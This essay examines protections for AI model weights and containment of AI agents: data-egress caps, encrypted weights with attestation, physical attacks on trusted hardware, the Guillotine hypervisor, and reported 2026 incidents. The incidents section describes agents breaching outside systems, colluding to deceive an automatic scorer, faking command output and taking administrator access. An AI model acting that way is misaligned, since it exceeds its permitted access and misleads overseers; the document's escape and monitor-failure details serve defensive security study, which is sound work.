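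The checks detect a theft but do not stop it unless the operator withholds each answer until it passes. A thief who controlled 10,000 servers could have each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone reacted. A hard cap on the total data leaving the servers prevents that, and the checks reduce how much of the remaining capacity a patient thief can use.

### Sending fewer bits

A laboratory can lower the cap further if it compresses its answers. The usual method is arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for tokens that a model predicted well. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a 50 per cent chance takes 1 bit and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance takes about 10. The sender and receiver both run the same small model to make these predictions, and the laboratory should choose one whose theft it could tolerate.

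Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used language models to compress real chatbot conversations. A model with 7 billion parameters reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size. With small add-ons trained on particular topics, the figure fell to 9 per cent, or 10 per cent when a program chose the add-on from the user's prompt alone.

The wording of an answer often doesn't matter to the user, so the model can also rewrite it more briefly before compression. On competition mathematics, rewriting and compression reduced solutions from Anthropic's Claude Opus to 3.9 per cent of their original size. Choosing the most compressible of ten rewrites reduced them to 3.4 per cent. Choosing solutions by size changed their accuracy by at most a few percentage points.

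The ten bits in the title come from a more radical method, similar to the game Twenty Questions. Claude Haiku, a smaller and weaker model outside the protected area, drafts an answer and writes ten yes/no questions about it. Opus, inside the area, answers each question with a single bit, and Haiku revises the draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of Haiku inside can generate the same ones. An average Opus solution to a competition problem is 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so ten bits are less than a thousandth of it.

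Of the problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger model got right, this procedure recovered 23 to 72 per cent on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. These figures overstate how well the method would work in real use, because Opus had access to the correct answer when it replied. The 72 per cent figure also comes from only 12 problems.

Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions and received nothing from Opus. On school-level word problems, it recovered 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with Opus's replies. On short Python tasks, the figures were 36 and 38 per cent. On competition mathematics, it recovered slightly more alone, 11 per cent against 7. Most of the recovery therefore came from Haiku reviewing its own work. When Opus wrote the questions for the Python tasks, recovery rose to about 52 per cent, so a better questioner might make the method more useful.

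Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered service on this basis, in which the most capable model sends only yes/no replies and a weaker one writes the text that users see. For now, brief rewrites are the more convincing result because they keep nearly all of the accuracy at about a thirtieth of the size. Both methods, however, require the sender and receiver to compute exactly the same thing, and small rounding differences that a verification server can tolerate may garble the rest of a compressed answer.

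### Where the cap loosens

A service with millions of users sends out a lot of text. Greenblatt cites a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that its models generate around 100 billion words a day, which is roughly 250 gigabytes uncompressed. With a cap at that level, a thief could take the 4-bit version of the 2.1-terabyte model in about two days. If the answers were compressed tenfold and the cap lowered to match, the theft would take three weeks. With recomputation and a limit of 0.5 per cent, the thief could hide at most about 1.25 gigabytes a day and would need 14 months.

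The last two gains cannot be multiplied together, because the amount of data a thief can hide despite recomputation depends on how many tokens the service sends, however much the laboratory compresses them. The cap must also be high enough for the busiest hour, which leaves spare capacity at night.

All these times assume that the thief can use every answer. That would be hard to conceal, because he would have to tamper with most of the traffic for weeks, and users might notice the answers getting worse. The laboratory can make his task harder by regularly reordering the model's neurons. This leaves the answers unchanged, but pieces of the model copied on different days no longer fit together without extra work. Even so, a cap protects a model far better if only the laboratory's staff use it than if it has a mass market.

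Images and video loosen the cap much faster. A one-megabyte picture takes as many bits as about 480,000 tokens of uncompressed text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests also limiting transfers between the parts of a system. If a language model sends written instructions to a separate image generator, a cap between the two can count only the language model's output. Only the looser outer limit would then protect the image generator's weights, and the arrangement does not help if one model produces both text and pictures.

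An egress limit restricts only the channels it is applied to, so it can't stop someone from taking a copy stored elsewhere or carrying out a drive by hand. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a less protected server and then needs only the key from the protected one. Any limit that lets the model's answers through will also let the key through. A thief who controls the servers could also run the model there for his own purposes without moving the weights. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, and thinks a laboratory could make it hard to do for long without detection.

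## The case for tying a model to approved machines

A cap on outgoing data delays a thief, but once he has the whole file, he can run the model on any suitable machine. Encryption can make the file useless to him. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and allows only approved chips to decrypt them, so anyone who copies the file gets half a terabyte or more of seemingly random numbers.

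The key that decrypts the weights is typically 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. About 10^77 keys of that length are possible, far too many to try. The developer now has to keep less than a line of text secret instead of hundreds of gigabytes, so protecting the disks, backups and cables that carry the encrypted file matters much less. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, allows the encrypted weights to be kept in ordinary cloud storage and requires strict protection for the key and the machines that use it.

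No egress limit can protect the key, because it is so small that it could be sent out in under 3 milliseconds at 100 kilobits a second. The scheme therefore works only if the key never exists outside hardware that can prevent it from leaving.

Developers also have a commercial reason to want this. It would let them run a model in someone else's data centre, or on a customer's premises, without giving the owner of the machines a usable copy. In May 2024, OpenAI called for AI chips that would let developers encrypt a model's weights for one particular chip or group of chips.

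### Loading a protected model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data too immature for large models, so the chip decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, where debugging tools don't work. The chip can also sign a statement of which code is running.

The white paper's design uses a key server, a separate service that guards the decryption key. Loading a model goes roughly like this:

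1. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a random key, and then encrypts that key with a second one that never leaves the key server.
2. The operator of the host machine starts the protected environment. The hardware computes fingerprints of the startup software, the operating system and the program that will load the model.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can use the public one to lock a message, but only the private one, which stays in the environment, can unlock it. The chip signs a document with the fingerprints and the public key. This is the attestation.
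4. The host passes the attestation to the key server together with the encrypted key. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match a program the developer has approved.
5. If they do, the server decrypts the weights' key, locks it with the public key and sends it back.
6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights inside the environment and starts the model.
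7. The user's software encrypts a question so that only the environment can read it, and the answer returns encrypted as well.

The host's operator handles these messages and can refuse to deliver them, but can't read the key or the weights. The last step is optional. A developer that only wants to protect its weights can let the service provider decrypt the questions first.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. The loading program can read every weight, so a bug or hidden leak in it would defeat the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to inspect its source code. They also recommend that each party compile the code independently and check that the results are identical. Otherwise, malicious code inserted on the build machine would become part of the approved program.

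Most of the computation runs on a GPU, which is separate from the host's main processor, so the protection has to cover both. Some GPUs have their own trusted execution environment and receive the weights encrypted. With other GPUs, the protected part of the main processor takes exclusive control of the device and sends it unencrypted data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight".

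NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, supports the first approach. Its *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that combines a protected main processor with a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. Each workload runs in its own small virtual machine, and a key server releases the decryption key only after attestation. NVIDIA promises that the host never has access to the unencrypted model. The promise does not cover flaws in the application, attacks that only shut the service down, or the security of networks and storage outside the protected hardware.

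### Who controls the key server

Anyone who can make the key server release a key can read the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the server, each of which requires trusting different people.

| Place of the key server | Advantage | Who might still obtain the key |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Often has built-in support for checking attestations | The provider, or an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud account |
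| A machine the developer owns | An attacker in the cloud account can't change the rules | Anyone who breaks into that machine or exploits a mistake in how it checks attestations |
| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected hardware | Anyone who defeats the hardware's protection or finds a flaw in the program |

The first is the most convenient and the weakest. An attacker with the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage and give himself permission to decrypt them. RAND's rules for SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third, which is awkward to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they shut down. A developer could leave the environment running all the time, but I expect any sensible one would want a backup of the key, which would then need the same protection.

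For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest disconnecting the key server except when the inference service has to decrypt the weights. The developer also has to withdraw approval from old loading programs. If one with a known flaw stays approved, an attacker can start it, pass attestation and use the flaw to get at the weights.

A stolen copy of the encrypted file remains a risk for as long as it exists, because the thief can wait years for someone to steal the key or break the cipher, perhaps with a quantum computer. Changing the key on the developer's own copies doesn't protect the stolen one. This is a good reason to keep guarding the file even when it is encrypted, though less strictly than the key.

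### What the SL5 Standard asks of the chip

Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to protect the model even when an attacker controls the host machine. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity key, stored where the host can't read it. The chip controls which parts of its memory the host can access. It must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting the results before restoring access. A large model runs across many chips, so the chips must also identify one another directly and encrypt the links between them.

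The rule against unsigned code covers everything from the chip's built-in software to the individual operations of a computation. The standard also calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, where the weights are readable during use. A chip that detects tampering might erase its secrets.

Commercial chips don't yet meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a trusted execution environment in the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who compromises that processor can undo the GPU's protection. Manufacturers' threat models also exclude physical attacks, but RAND requires protection against them from SL4 upwards.

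Permitted operations can be dangerous in combination. One might move numbers around in memory, and another might return results to the user. Both are normal, but a hostile host could try to arrange a series of such operations so that the returned results contain weights. Checking each operation's signature wouldn't prevent this.

Thiergart and colleagues mention two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, excludes the main processor from the parts that must be trustworthy and uses software in the AI chip to check that operations follow an approved sequence. Alternatively, a laboratory can merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or together. It could do this without the manufacturer's help, but the software would be more complicated.

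Both remedies should be easiest to apply to a service that only answers questions, since it repeats much the same sequence for every token. The draft leaves open whether they can also cover training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings, and whether suitable chips will be available. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to negotiate the security features with manufacturers early and to test a sample of the chips on delivery.

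### Attacks by people who can open the machine

In 2025, academic researchers showed how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters by publishing three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires someone to install a device inside the server.

Researchers at universities in Belgium and Britain developed Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, one of the universities, they extracted sensitive data from highly protected cloud servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. The attack worked against protections from both Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that neither company seemed concerned, because the attacker needs physical access. The same researchers had already broken AMD's protection in late 2024 with equipment worth $10.

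In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University obtained the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reported that the attack took less than 45 minutes.

Both of those attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. *TEE.fail*, also presented as a conference poster (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended the threat to servers with newer memory, again for under $1,000 according to CyberInsider. The team extracted keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers as saying that such keys also compromise the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs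 and let an attacker run AI workloads without any protection. Thiergart and colleagues later criticised Blackwell for this dependence on the host processor.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one machine. Its holder can pass off an exposed machine as a protected one, as the WireTap researchers explained to The Hacker News (2025). If a key server accepts the false attestation, it releases the key to the weights, and the attacker can decrypt them. A developer that accepts any genuine chip therefore relies on the physical security of every such chip, including those an attacker has bought.

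The prices are hard to reconcile with the technology's aim. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, wants to make attacks on protected data economically unattractive. Equipment for $1,000 is a negligible expense for someone trying to steal a leading AI model, although the thief also has to get near a suitable machine and know how to use the equipment.

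In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the research it addressed concerned its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. Intel continued to treat physical attacks as out of scope. That fairly describes what it sells, but it means Intel offers a developer no protection against physical attacks by the building's owner.

A thorough repair would require new processors. The September 2026 paper *TEE Anchor* traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt their main memory, which a software update can't change. Intel's older protection for ordinary PCs resisted such attacks because it varied the encryption every time the processor wrote to memory. Manufacturers therefore know at least one design that helps, though applying it to the much larger memory of a server may add a lot of overhead.

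For existing machines, the paper proposes an additional endorsement from the organisation that operates them. A key server could then require a machine to be in a well-guarded data centre, rather than relying only on a valid signature from an unknown chip. This seems a sensible stopgap, but its security depends on guards and staff as well as on the chip.

Unfortunately, developers need this technology most in buildings they don't control. A laboratory can keep strangers away from machines on its own guarded premises, and encrypted weights provide a second line of defence. On a customer's premises or in a foreign cloud, the person the laboratory wants to keep out may own the server and have as much time as he needs to open it. NVIDIA advertises its architecture for companies that run proprietary models on their own infrastructure. I would trust it to stop a curious administrator, but not a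 state that owns the building.

Some of the attacks don't require physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret and, as the title implies, an insecure machine can then prove that it is up to date. This weakens the makers' argument that physical security is enough, though EPYC Milan dates from 2021 and the result doesn't show that newer processors have the same flaw. The paper also describes AMD's defences against related attacks on memory as selective.

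### What an approved operator can still do

If no one defeats the hardware's protections, binding controls where someone can run a copied file. It does not affect what an employee, or an intruder using the employee's account, does with the model on an approved machine.

Someone who controls the list of approved programs is even more dangerous, because they can approve one that writes out the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the rules for decryption is in effect allowed to decrypt. Laboratories can require two people to agree to such a change, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone.

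The model also needs protection before it is encrypted, because training usually takes place outside a trusted execution environment and leaves readable weights on the training machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest hardening those machines and destroying the readable copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready. For the riskiest models, a developer could instead train inside a trusted execution environment, so that even its own staff never have direct access to the weights. This would avoid the forgotten readable copies that RAND worries about, but it requires enough protected hardware for an entire training run.

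### Recording the traffic instead of trusting the chip

Two rival states that want to check each other's use of AI have an even harder problem, because each may suspect the other, or the manufacturer, of tampering with the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which neither state has to trust the other's chips. The paper is a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

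Cankaya doubts that anyone can prove that a modern chip has no hidden changes. Researchers have demonstrated malicious alterations that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. He also doubts that commercial suppliers could resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

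His system therefore lets a cluster of perhaps a few hundred AI chips communicate with the outside only through monitored optical fibres. On each fibre, a splitter copies the light to a recording device called a network tap. The simplest splitters are strands of glass fused together, which both states can inspect under a microscope. The tap computes short fingerprints of the traffic and sends only these to the inspecting state. The state that owns the machines keeps the traffic and receives a copy of everything the tap sends, so that it can check for leaks.

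Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random. The owner must produce the matching data in an isolated room on its own site, where three sets of computers repeat the original computation. Each state trusts one set, and a third party trusts the last. A verdict leaves the room only if all three agree. Repeating a large model's work takes fast chips that nobody fully trusts, so a small, simple computer gives them the inputs but withholds the claimed result. This prevents a compromised chip from just returning the expected answer.

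The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre. If one computation in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Cankaya assumes that a state which has signed an agreement wants to hide its cheating and would therefore be deterred by a good chance of discovery. That assumption is reasonable for a treaty, but much less useful against a thief who doesn't mind being discovered once he has the weights.

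The taps could be added to existing machines, and Cankaya hopes they can be installed within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. Chips that meet the SL5 requirements would take years. But the system still needs guards, inspections and protection against signals that bypass the cables. Parts of it have not been built, including the required traffic filter in fixed circuitry. The two states would also have to agree on how to tell cheating from an ordinary fault, since a single flipped bit can make a fingerprint fail.

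If a model were sent out through a monitored cable, the taps would record fingerprints that its owner might later have to explain, but the copy would already be gone. The taps would not record a copy running at an unmonitored site. Binding a model to approved machines offers protection that recording cannot, because an encrypted copy is useless at such a site without the key.

Cankaya's draft also proposes a partial way to prove that someone has deleted a model. Inspectors could fill all of a machine's memory and storage with random data and then request random pieces of it. A machine that still held the weights wouldn't have room for all the random data and would fail some of the requests, provided it couldn't fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. He estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole cluster and hours for its drives. The test can't detect copies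 kept elsewhere.

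## The case for isolating a model against its own actions

Unlike a thief, who has to find a way in, a misbehaving model already runs on machines that the developer has approved, so encrypted weights and attestation do little to stop it. An agent that writes and runs code can also learn about the machine it works on from its files, settings and error messages. If the developer runs thousands of copies, each can try something different. Protection against a model therefore has to begin inside the isolated area, with the programs and processors next to the model.

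An agent's weights are usually stored on servers with AI chips, while its commands run in a sandbox, a separate, restricted computer set aside for that purpose. An agent that gets out of its sandbox can attack other systems without its weights moving. Copying the weights to another machine would be a further and much larger step, though people use the word "escape" for both.

### The AI box

Long before advanced AI agents existed, researchers were debating whether people could keep one in a sealed box. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) warns that an advanced AI might copy itself to other computers and avoid attention until people could no longer control it. It might do this in pursuit of almost any goal, because most goals are easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gains resources and improves itself.

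A perfectly sealed AI system would be useless, because nobody could learn anything from it. Any useful answer gives the system a way to affect the outside world, because the people who read it may act on it. The limits on outgoing data that protect a model's weights are far too loose to prevent this, since a persuasive message may need only a few hundred tokens.

Yampolskiy had earlier proposed much tighter limits, such as a small number of yes/no answers that a secure program shuffles before anyone sees them. Ten yes/no answers can distinguish only 1,024 (2^10) messages, too few to convey an argument. But the answers can still be false, and if the question is whether a new design is safe to build, one false "yes" may be enough to cause harm.

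The other objection is that an AI might persuade its guards to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tested this with a role-playing game in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Babcock and colleagues take his experiment and a later replication as reason to think that containment is difficult. The evidence is informal, and nobody knows how well a person imitates a superhuman AI, but it does show that a guard who firmly intends to keep an AI contained may still let it out.

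The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought nobody could control a superior intelligence. Babcock and colleagues agree that confinement is not a permanent solution. They want to use it while developers test a system and correct its faults, since developers are unlikely to make it safe on the first attempt.

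### Physical isolation as one layer

The 2017 guidelines list physical isolation as one of five kinds of barrier. The other four are software:

- programming languages that prevent a program from introducing new code;
- operating system features that switch off most of what a program may request;
- virtual machines, which divide one computer into several separate ones;
- emulators, which imitate a processor instruction by instruction and are very slow.

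Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one does not let an attacker through the others. They found that every major virtual machine and sandbox product they examined had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, and they saw no reason to think any would withstand an attacker more intelligent than a human.

An air gap has no such flaws, but it only cuts the AI off from outside networks. The AI could still tamper with its tests, disable the monitoring, or hide something in the hardware that survives a restart. Tampering with the tests matters most, because researchers who see falsified results may conclude that the AI is safe and connect it to the internet themselves.

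How much isolation a laboratory will accept depends on the cost. Babcock and colleagues distinguish three degrees:

| Degree | Whom it suits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Researchers who don't expect a breakthrough and want no inconvenience | Firewalls, virtual machines, sandboxes |
| Medium | Researchers who may have a human-level system and accept modest costs | Specialised hardware, outside supervision in real time, no memory of the researchers between runs |
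| Heavy | Anyone who has to contain a superintelligence | A few yes/no answers, computation on encrypted data, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

They expected competition to keep laboratories from adopting heavy containment, because any laboratory that did would fall behind. Most earlier research had still focused on heavy measures, and they wanted more work on lighter ones.

The guidelines' advice on secrecy has held up less well. They recommended keeping information about the container, the researchers and human psychology from the AI, and described this as feasible because researchers control everything it learns from. Developers now train large models on much of the public internet, which includes psychology books, manuals for common software and, presumably, the guidelines. A laboratory can still hide the details of its own installation, but it can no longer assume that the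 model knows nothing about people or computers.

### Guillotine

*GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a design for isolating an AI down to the wiring of the processor. The design is a hypervisor, a program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The researchers, from Harvard and Princeton, presented it at a workshop on operating systems. They note that RAND's work on model weights deals with theft, whereas theirs deals with a malicious AI in general.

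An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the programs it supervises. It leaves traces in the cores' caches and other internal stores, and a program can sometimes work out from those traces what the hypervisor has been doing. A hostile model could use them to learn how its containment works.

Guillotine removes the sharing. Model cores run only the model's software, hypervisor cores run only the supervisor, and each kind has its own memory. No wire leads from a model core to the supervisor's memory, but wires in the other direction let the supervisor pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one step at a time, wipe it or switch it off. The supervisor also sets the model's memory so that no new machine code can run there, which is meant to stop a model from rewriting itself.

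The model cannot touch any device directly, whether a disk, a network card or even the GPUs that do most of its computation. It goes through a monitored port instead:

1. The model core writes a request into a small area of memory that it shares with the supervisor, and signals a hypervisor core. A hardware limit on these signals prevents the model from overwhelming the supervisor with them.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request and can record, change or refuse it.
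3. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared area and signals the model core.

A supervisor that does so little can be a small program, and Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that it works correctly. The supervisor also identifies itself to every computer it contacts, so that the other computer can detect that it is dealing with a potentially dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines to prevent models from improving one another. That rule covers only direct connections, so two models could still exchange messages through any third machine that both can write to.

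When something goes wrong, the system can move the model through six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model can receive any input and send any output through the monitored ports |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on for examination |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables in a way that staff can reverse |
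| Decapitation | The machinery damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables and cooling |

The supervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but cannot relax it. Seven administrators can do either from a separate console, with five votes needed to relax it and three to tighten it. If a model wins over four administrators, they still can't relax the isolation, and the other three can shut the model down. If it wins over five, they can relax the isolation, and the other two don't have enough votes to tighten it. If the console and the supervisor lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

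Three votes also appear to be enough to destroy the site, since the rule for tightening makes no exception for the last level. That gives a few angry or deceived administrators a lot of power. Destroying the site also does nothing about a backup elsewhere or a copy that has already left.

### What Guillotine depends on

The design needs new processors, because today's chips don't separate model and supervisor in this way. Some parts would be simpler, since a model core doesn't need the features that let ordinary virtual machines share memory safely. But a manufacturer would still have to design and produce a special chip, which takes years, and customers would have to want it. Mickens and colleagues admit that Guillotine makes a model more expensive to operate. They want laws to require it for the most dangerous models, with in-person inspections and reduced liability for companies that comply.

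They report neither a prototype nor measurements. Their design could slow a large model considerably, because the model makes many requests to the GPU and each one passes through a supervisor core. An experiment would be needed to show whether merging requests keeps the slowdown tolerable.

The design also covers only a finished model in use, but laboratories run their least understood models during training and testing, when software changes constantly. An agent also needs somewhere to run the code it writes. If that is a sandbox on another machine, Guillotine can inspect the commands sent to the sandbox but does not isolate it. The SL5 Standard has a similar division between the enclave and the machines for experiments. More specific measures against misaligned models are planned for the standard.

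Guillotine depends most of all on a detector that flags when a model misbehaves. Mickens and colleagues suggest some possible designs, such as filtering questions and answers or interrupting the model when its internal calculations enter a dangerous region, but they leave the choice to others. The six levels protect against an attack only if the detector catches it. Otherwise, the model stays at the standard level and can send almost anything.

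### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet without permission and broke into the production systems of the model platform Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". It had no direct internet access, but it was not physically cut off, because it had a controlled route for installing software. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), neither mentions a loss of weights nor rules one out.

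Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately helped one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers' remit did not include the extent of the break-in, so their work cannot show whether any weights were copied out.

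On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left internet access open, so the test environment was not physically cut off, and that no model copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, a more ordinary motive than the older literature had led people to expect. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. A developer can't rely on a model's lack of grand ambitions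 to prevent such attacks, because an impossible task and enough time to work on it may be enough to cause one.

The Anthropic case shows another danger, that telling a model it is isolated can make it less careful, which does harm if it is not in fact isolated. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it took real companies for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest, an internal research model, eventually stopped of its own accord. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

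### What an air gap would have changed

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that, under current systems, laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments. That is a fair judgement of filtered environments, but neither incident tested a real air gap, which would very probably have kept the agents away from the outside companies if someone had checked it. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company noticed it only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

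An air gap around the whole laboratory would have protected OpenAI's own systems much less. By 19 July, the agents had gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, which they could have done without any outside connection. The 2017 guidelines' warning about monitoring also proved correct. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 per cent of the transcripts his team examined contained false command output, which the agents had produced deliberately as small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders or monitors read. Both statements may be correct if the logs accurately recorded the false output, but anyone reading those logs would still be misled.

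Guillotine has an advantage here, at least in theory, because its supervisor records requests from separate hardware that the model can't reach. A sandbox would need a similar recorder outside the agent's control.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient". The company now requires stronger sandboxes for risky code and two independent layers of network isolation around them. High-risk work cannot have direct or indirect internet access, although some of it can still use a service that supplies stored copies of internet content. These measures are stricter filters, but OpenAI has not adopted a general air gap.

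It also moved the weights of the models mainly responsible into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. By 23 July, staff had reported that every model in that family was shut down and its weights were locked away. On 29 July, they shut down another checkpoint that the first search had missed. A developer evidently needs a good inventory of a model's copies to lock it away, even on its own machines.

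### Noticing in time

The July incidents also suggest how accurate a detector would have to be. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six. A detector that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others would have raised 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. Its alarms would be too unreliable to justify cutting a data centre's cables. The early levels of Guillotine, which restrict or examine a model without destroying anything, are therefore likely to matter much more in practice than the last two.

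OpenAI is more optimistic about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But this test was done in hindsight, and OpenAI had used the incident to improve its search for this kind of behaviour. Such a monitor also needs the model to write down its plans, which these agents did quite openly. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

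An alarm also has to lead to action. An OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced that activity to the hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues worried that developers would ignore or switch off tripwires that seemed to give false alarms. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on automatic shutdown.

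### Models that copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tested them on the skills needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. The models' success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute cautioned that the tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

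A model's success rate at single steps is a poor guide to its success at the whole task. Suppose, for illustration, that replication takes five steps and a model has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding at each. If the attempts are independent, its chance of completing all five steps is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If it can try each step three times, the chance rises to about 72 per cent. Even imperfect isolation is useful because it can add steps and allow a monitor to stop the model after a failed attempt.

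The July incidents somewhat weaken the institute's caveat, since agents kept up an attack on real, defended systems for days. But breaking into a company takes only commands and stolen passwords. To copy itself, a large model would also have to read its own weights, transfer half a terabyte or more of data, and find a machine with enough GPU memory to run the copy.

It could avoid most of that by staying where it is. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, expects that within six months agents will be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, using its computers without permission. She fears that later, more capable models could join it and weaken the company's monitoring from within. This is her personal forecast, made in late August, and the July agents were hardly trying to stay hidden. If she is right, though, an air gap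 around the company would not stop such a deployment, because the weights and the chips to run them are already inside.

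## The case against strict isolation

Strict isolation requires time and money from a laboratory even if no one ever attacks it, and critics think it requires too much. They also argue that rivals can get much of the same capability without stealing any files, so isolation would not be worthwhile even if it required little time or money.

### What isolation takes away

A company that depends on subscriptions would lose that income if it put its model behind an air gap, and its customers would lose access to it. A ministry that runs the same model on its own closed network avoids both losses because all its users are already on that network.

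An isolated model also can't get live data from the web, so it has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it. This hardly affects an analyst translating captured documents, but it is a problem for someone who needs this morning's prices.

Isolation also slows updates. The developer of an online service can withdraw a faulty model within hours, but when systems are isolated, staff have to check the replacement, bring it in and install it at every site. Known flaws therefore stay unpatched longer, although fewer attackers can reach them.

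Researchers probably lose the most. Many of their experiments depend on the result of the previous one, so a small delay at each step adds up:

experiments in sequence per year = 365 ÷ (days per experiment + days of delay)

If a laboratory runs two-day experiments one after another, and security checks add a day to each, the number it can complete falls from about 182 a year to about 122. These durations are invented. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If progress slowed in proportion to the number of experiments, each halving would take about 12 months. After a year, the isolated laboratory would have doubled its efficiency, while an open one would have multiplied it by about 2.8.

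Defenders of isolation can dispute this calculation. If experiments already wait in a queue for chips, staff can review the code during the wait, so the review may add no delay. The SL5 Standard also keeps experiments on small models outside the enclave, where code needs less review.

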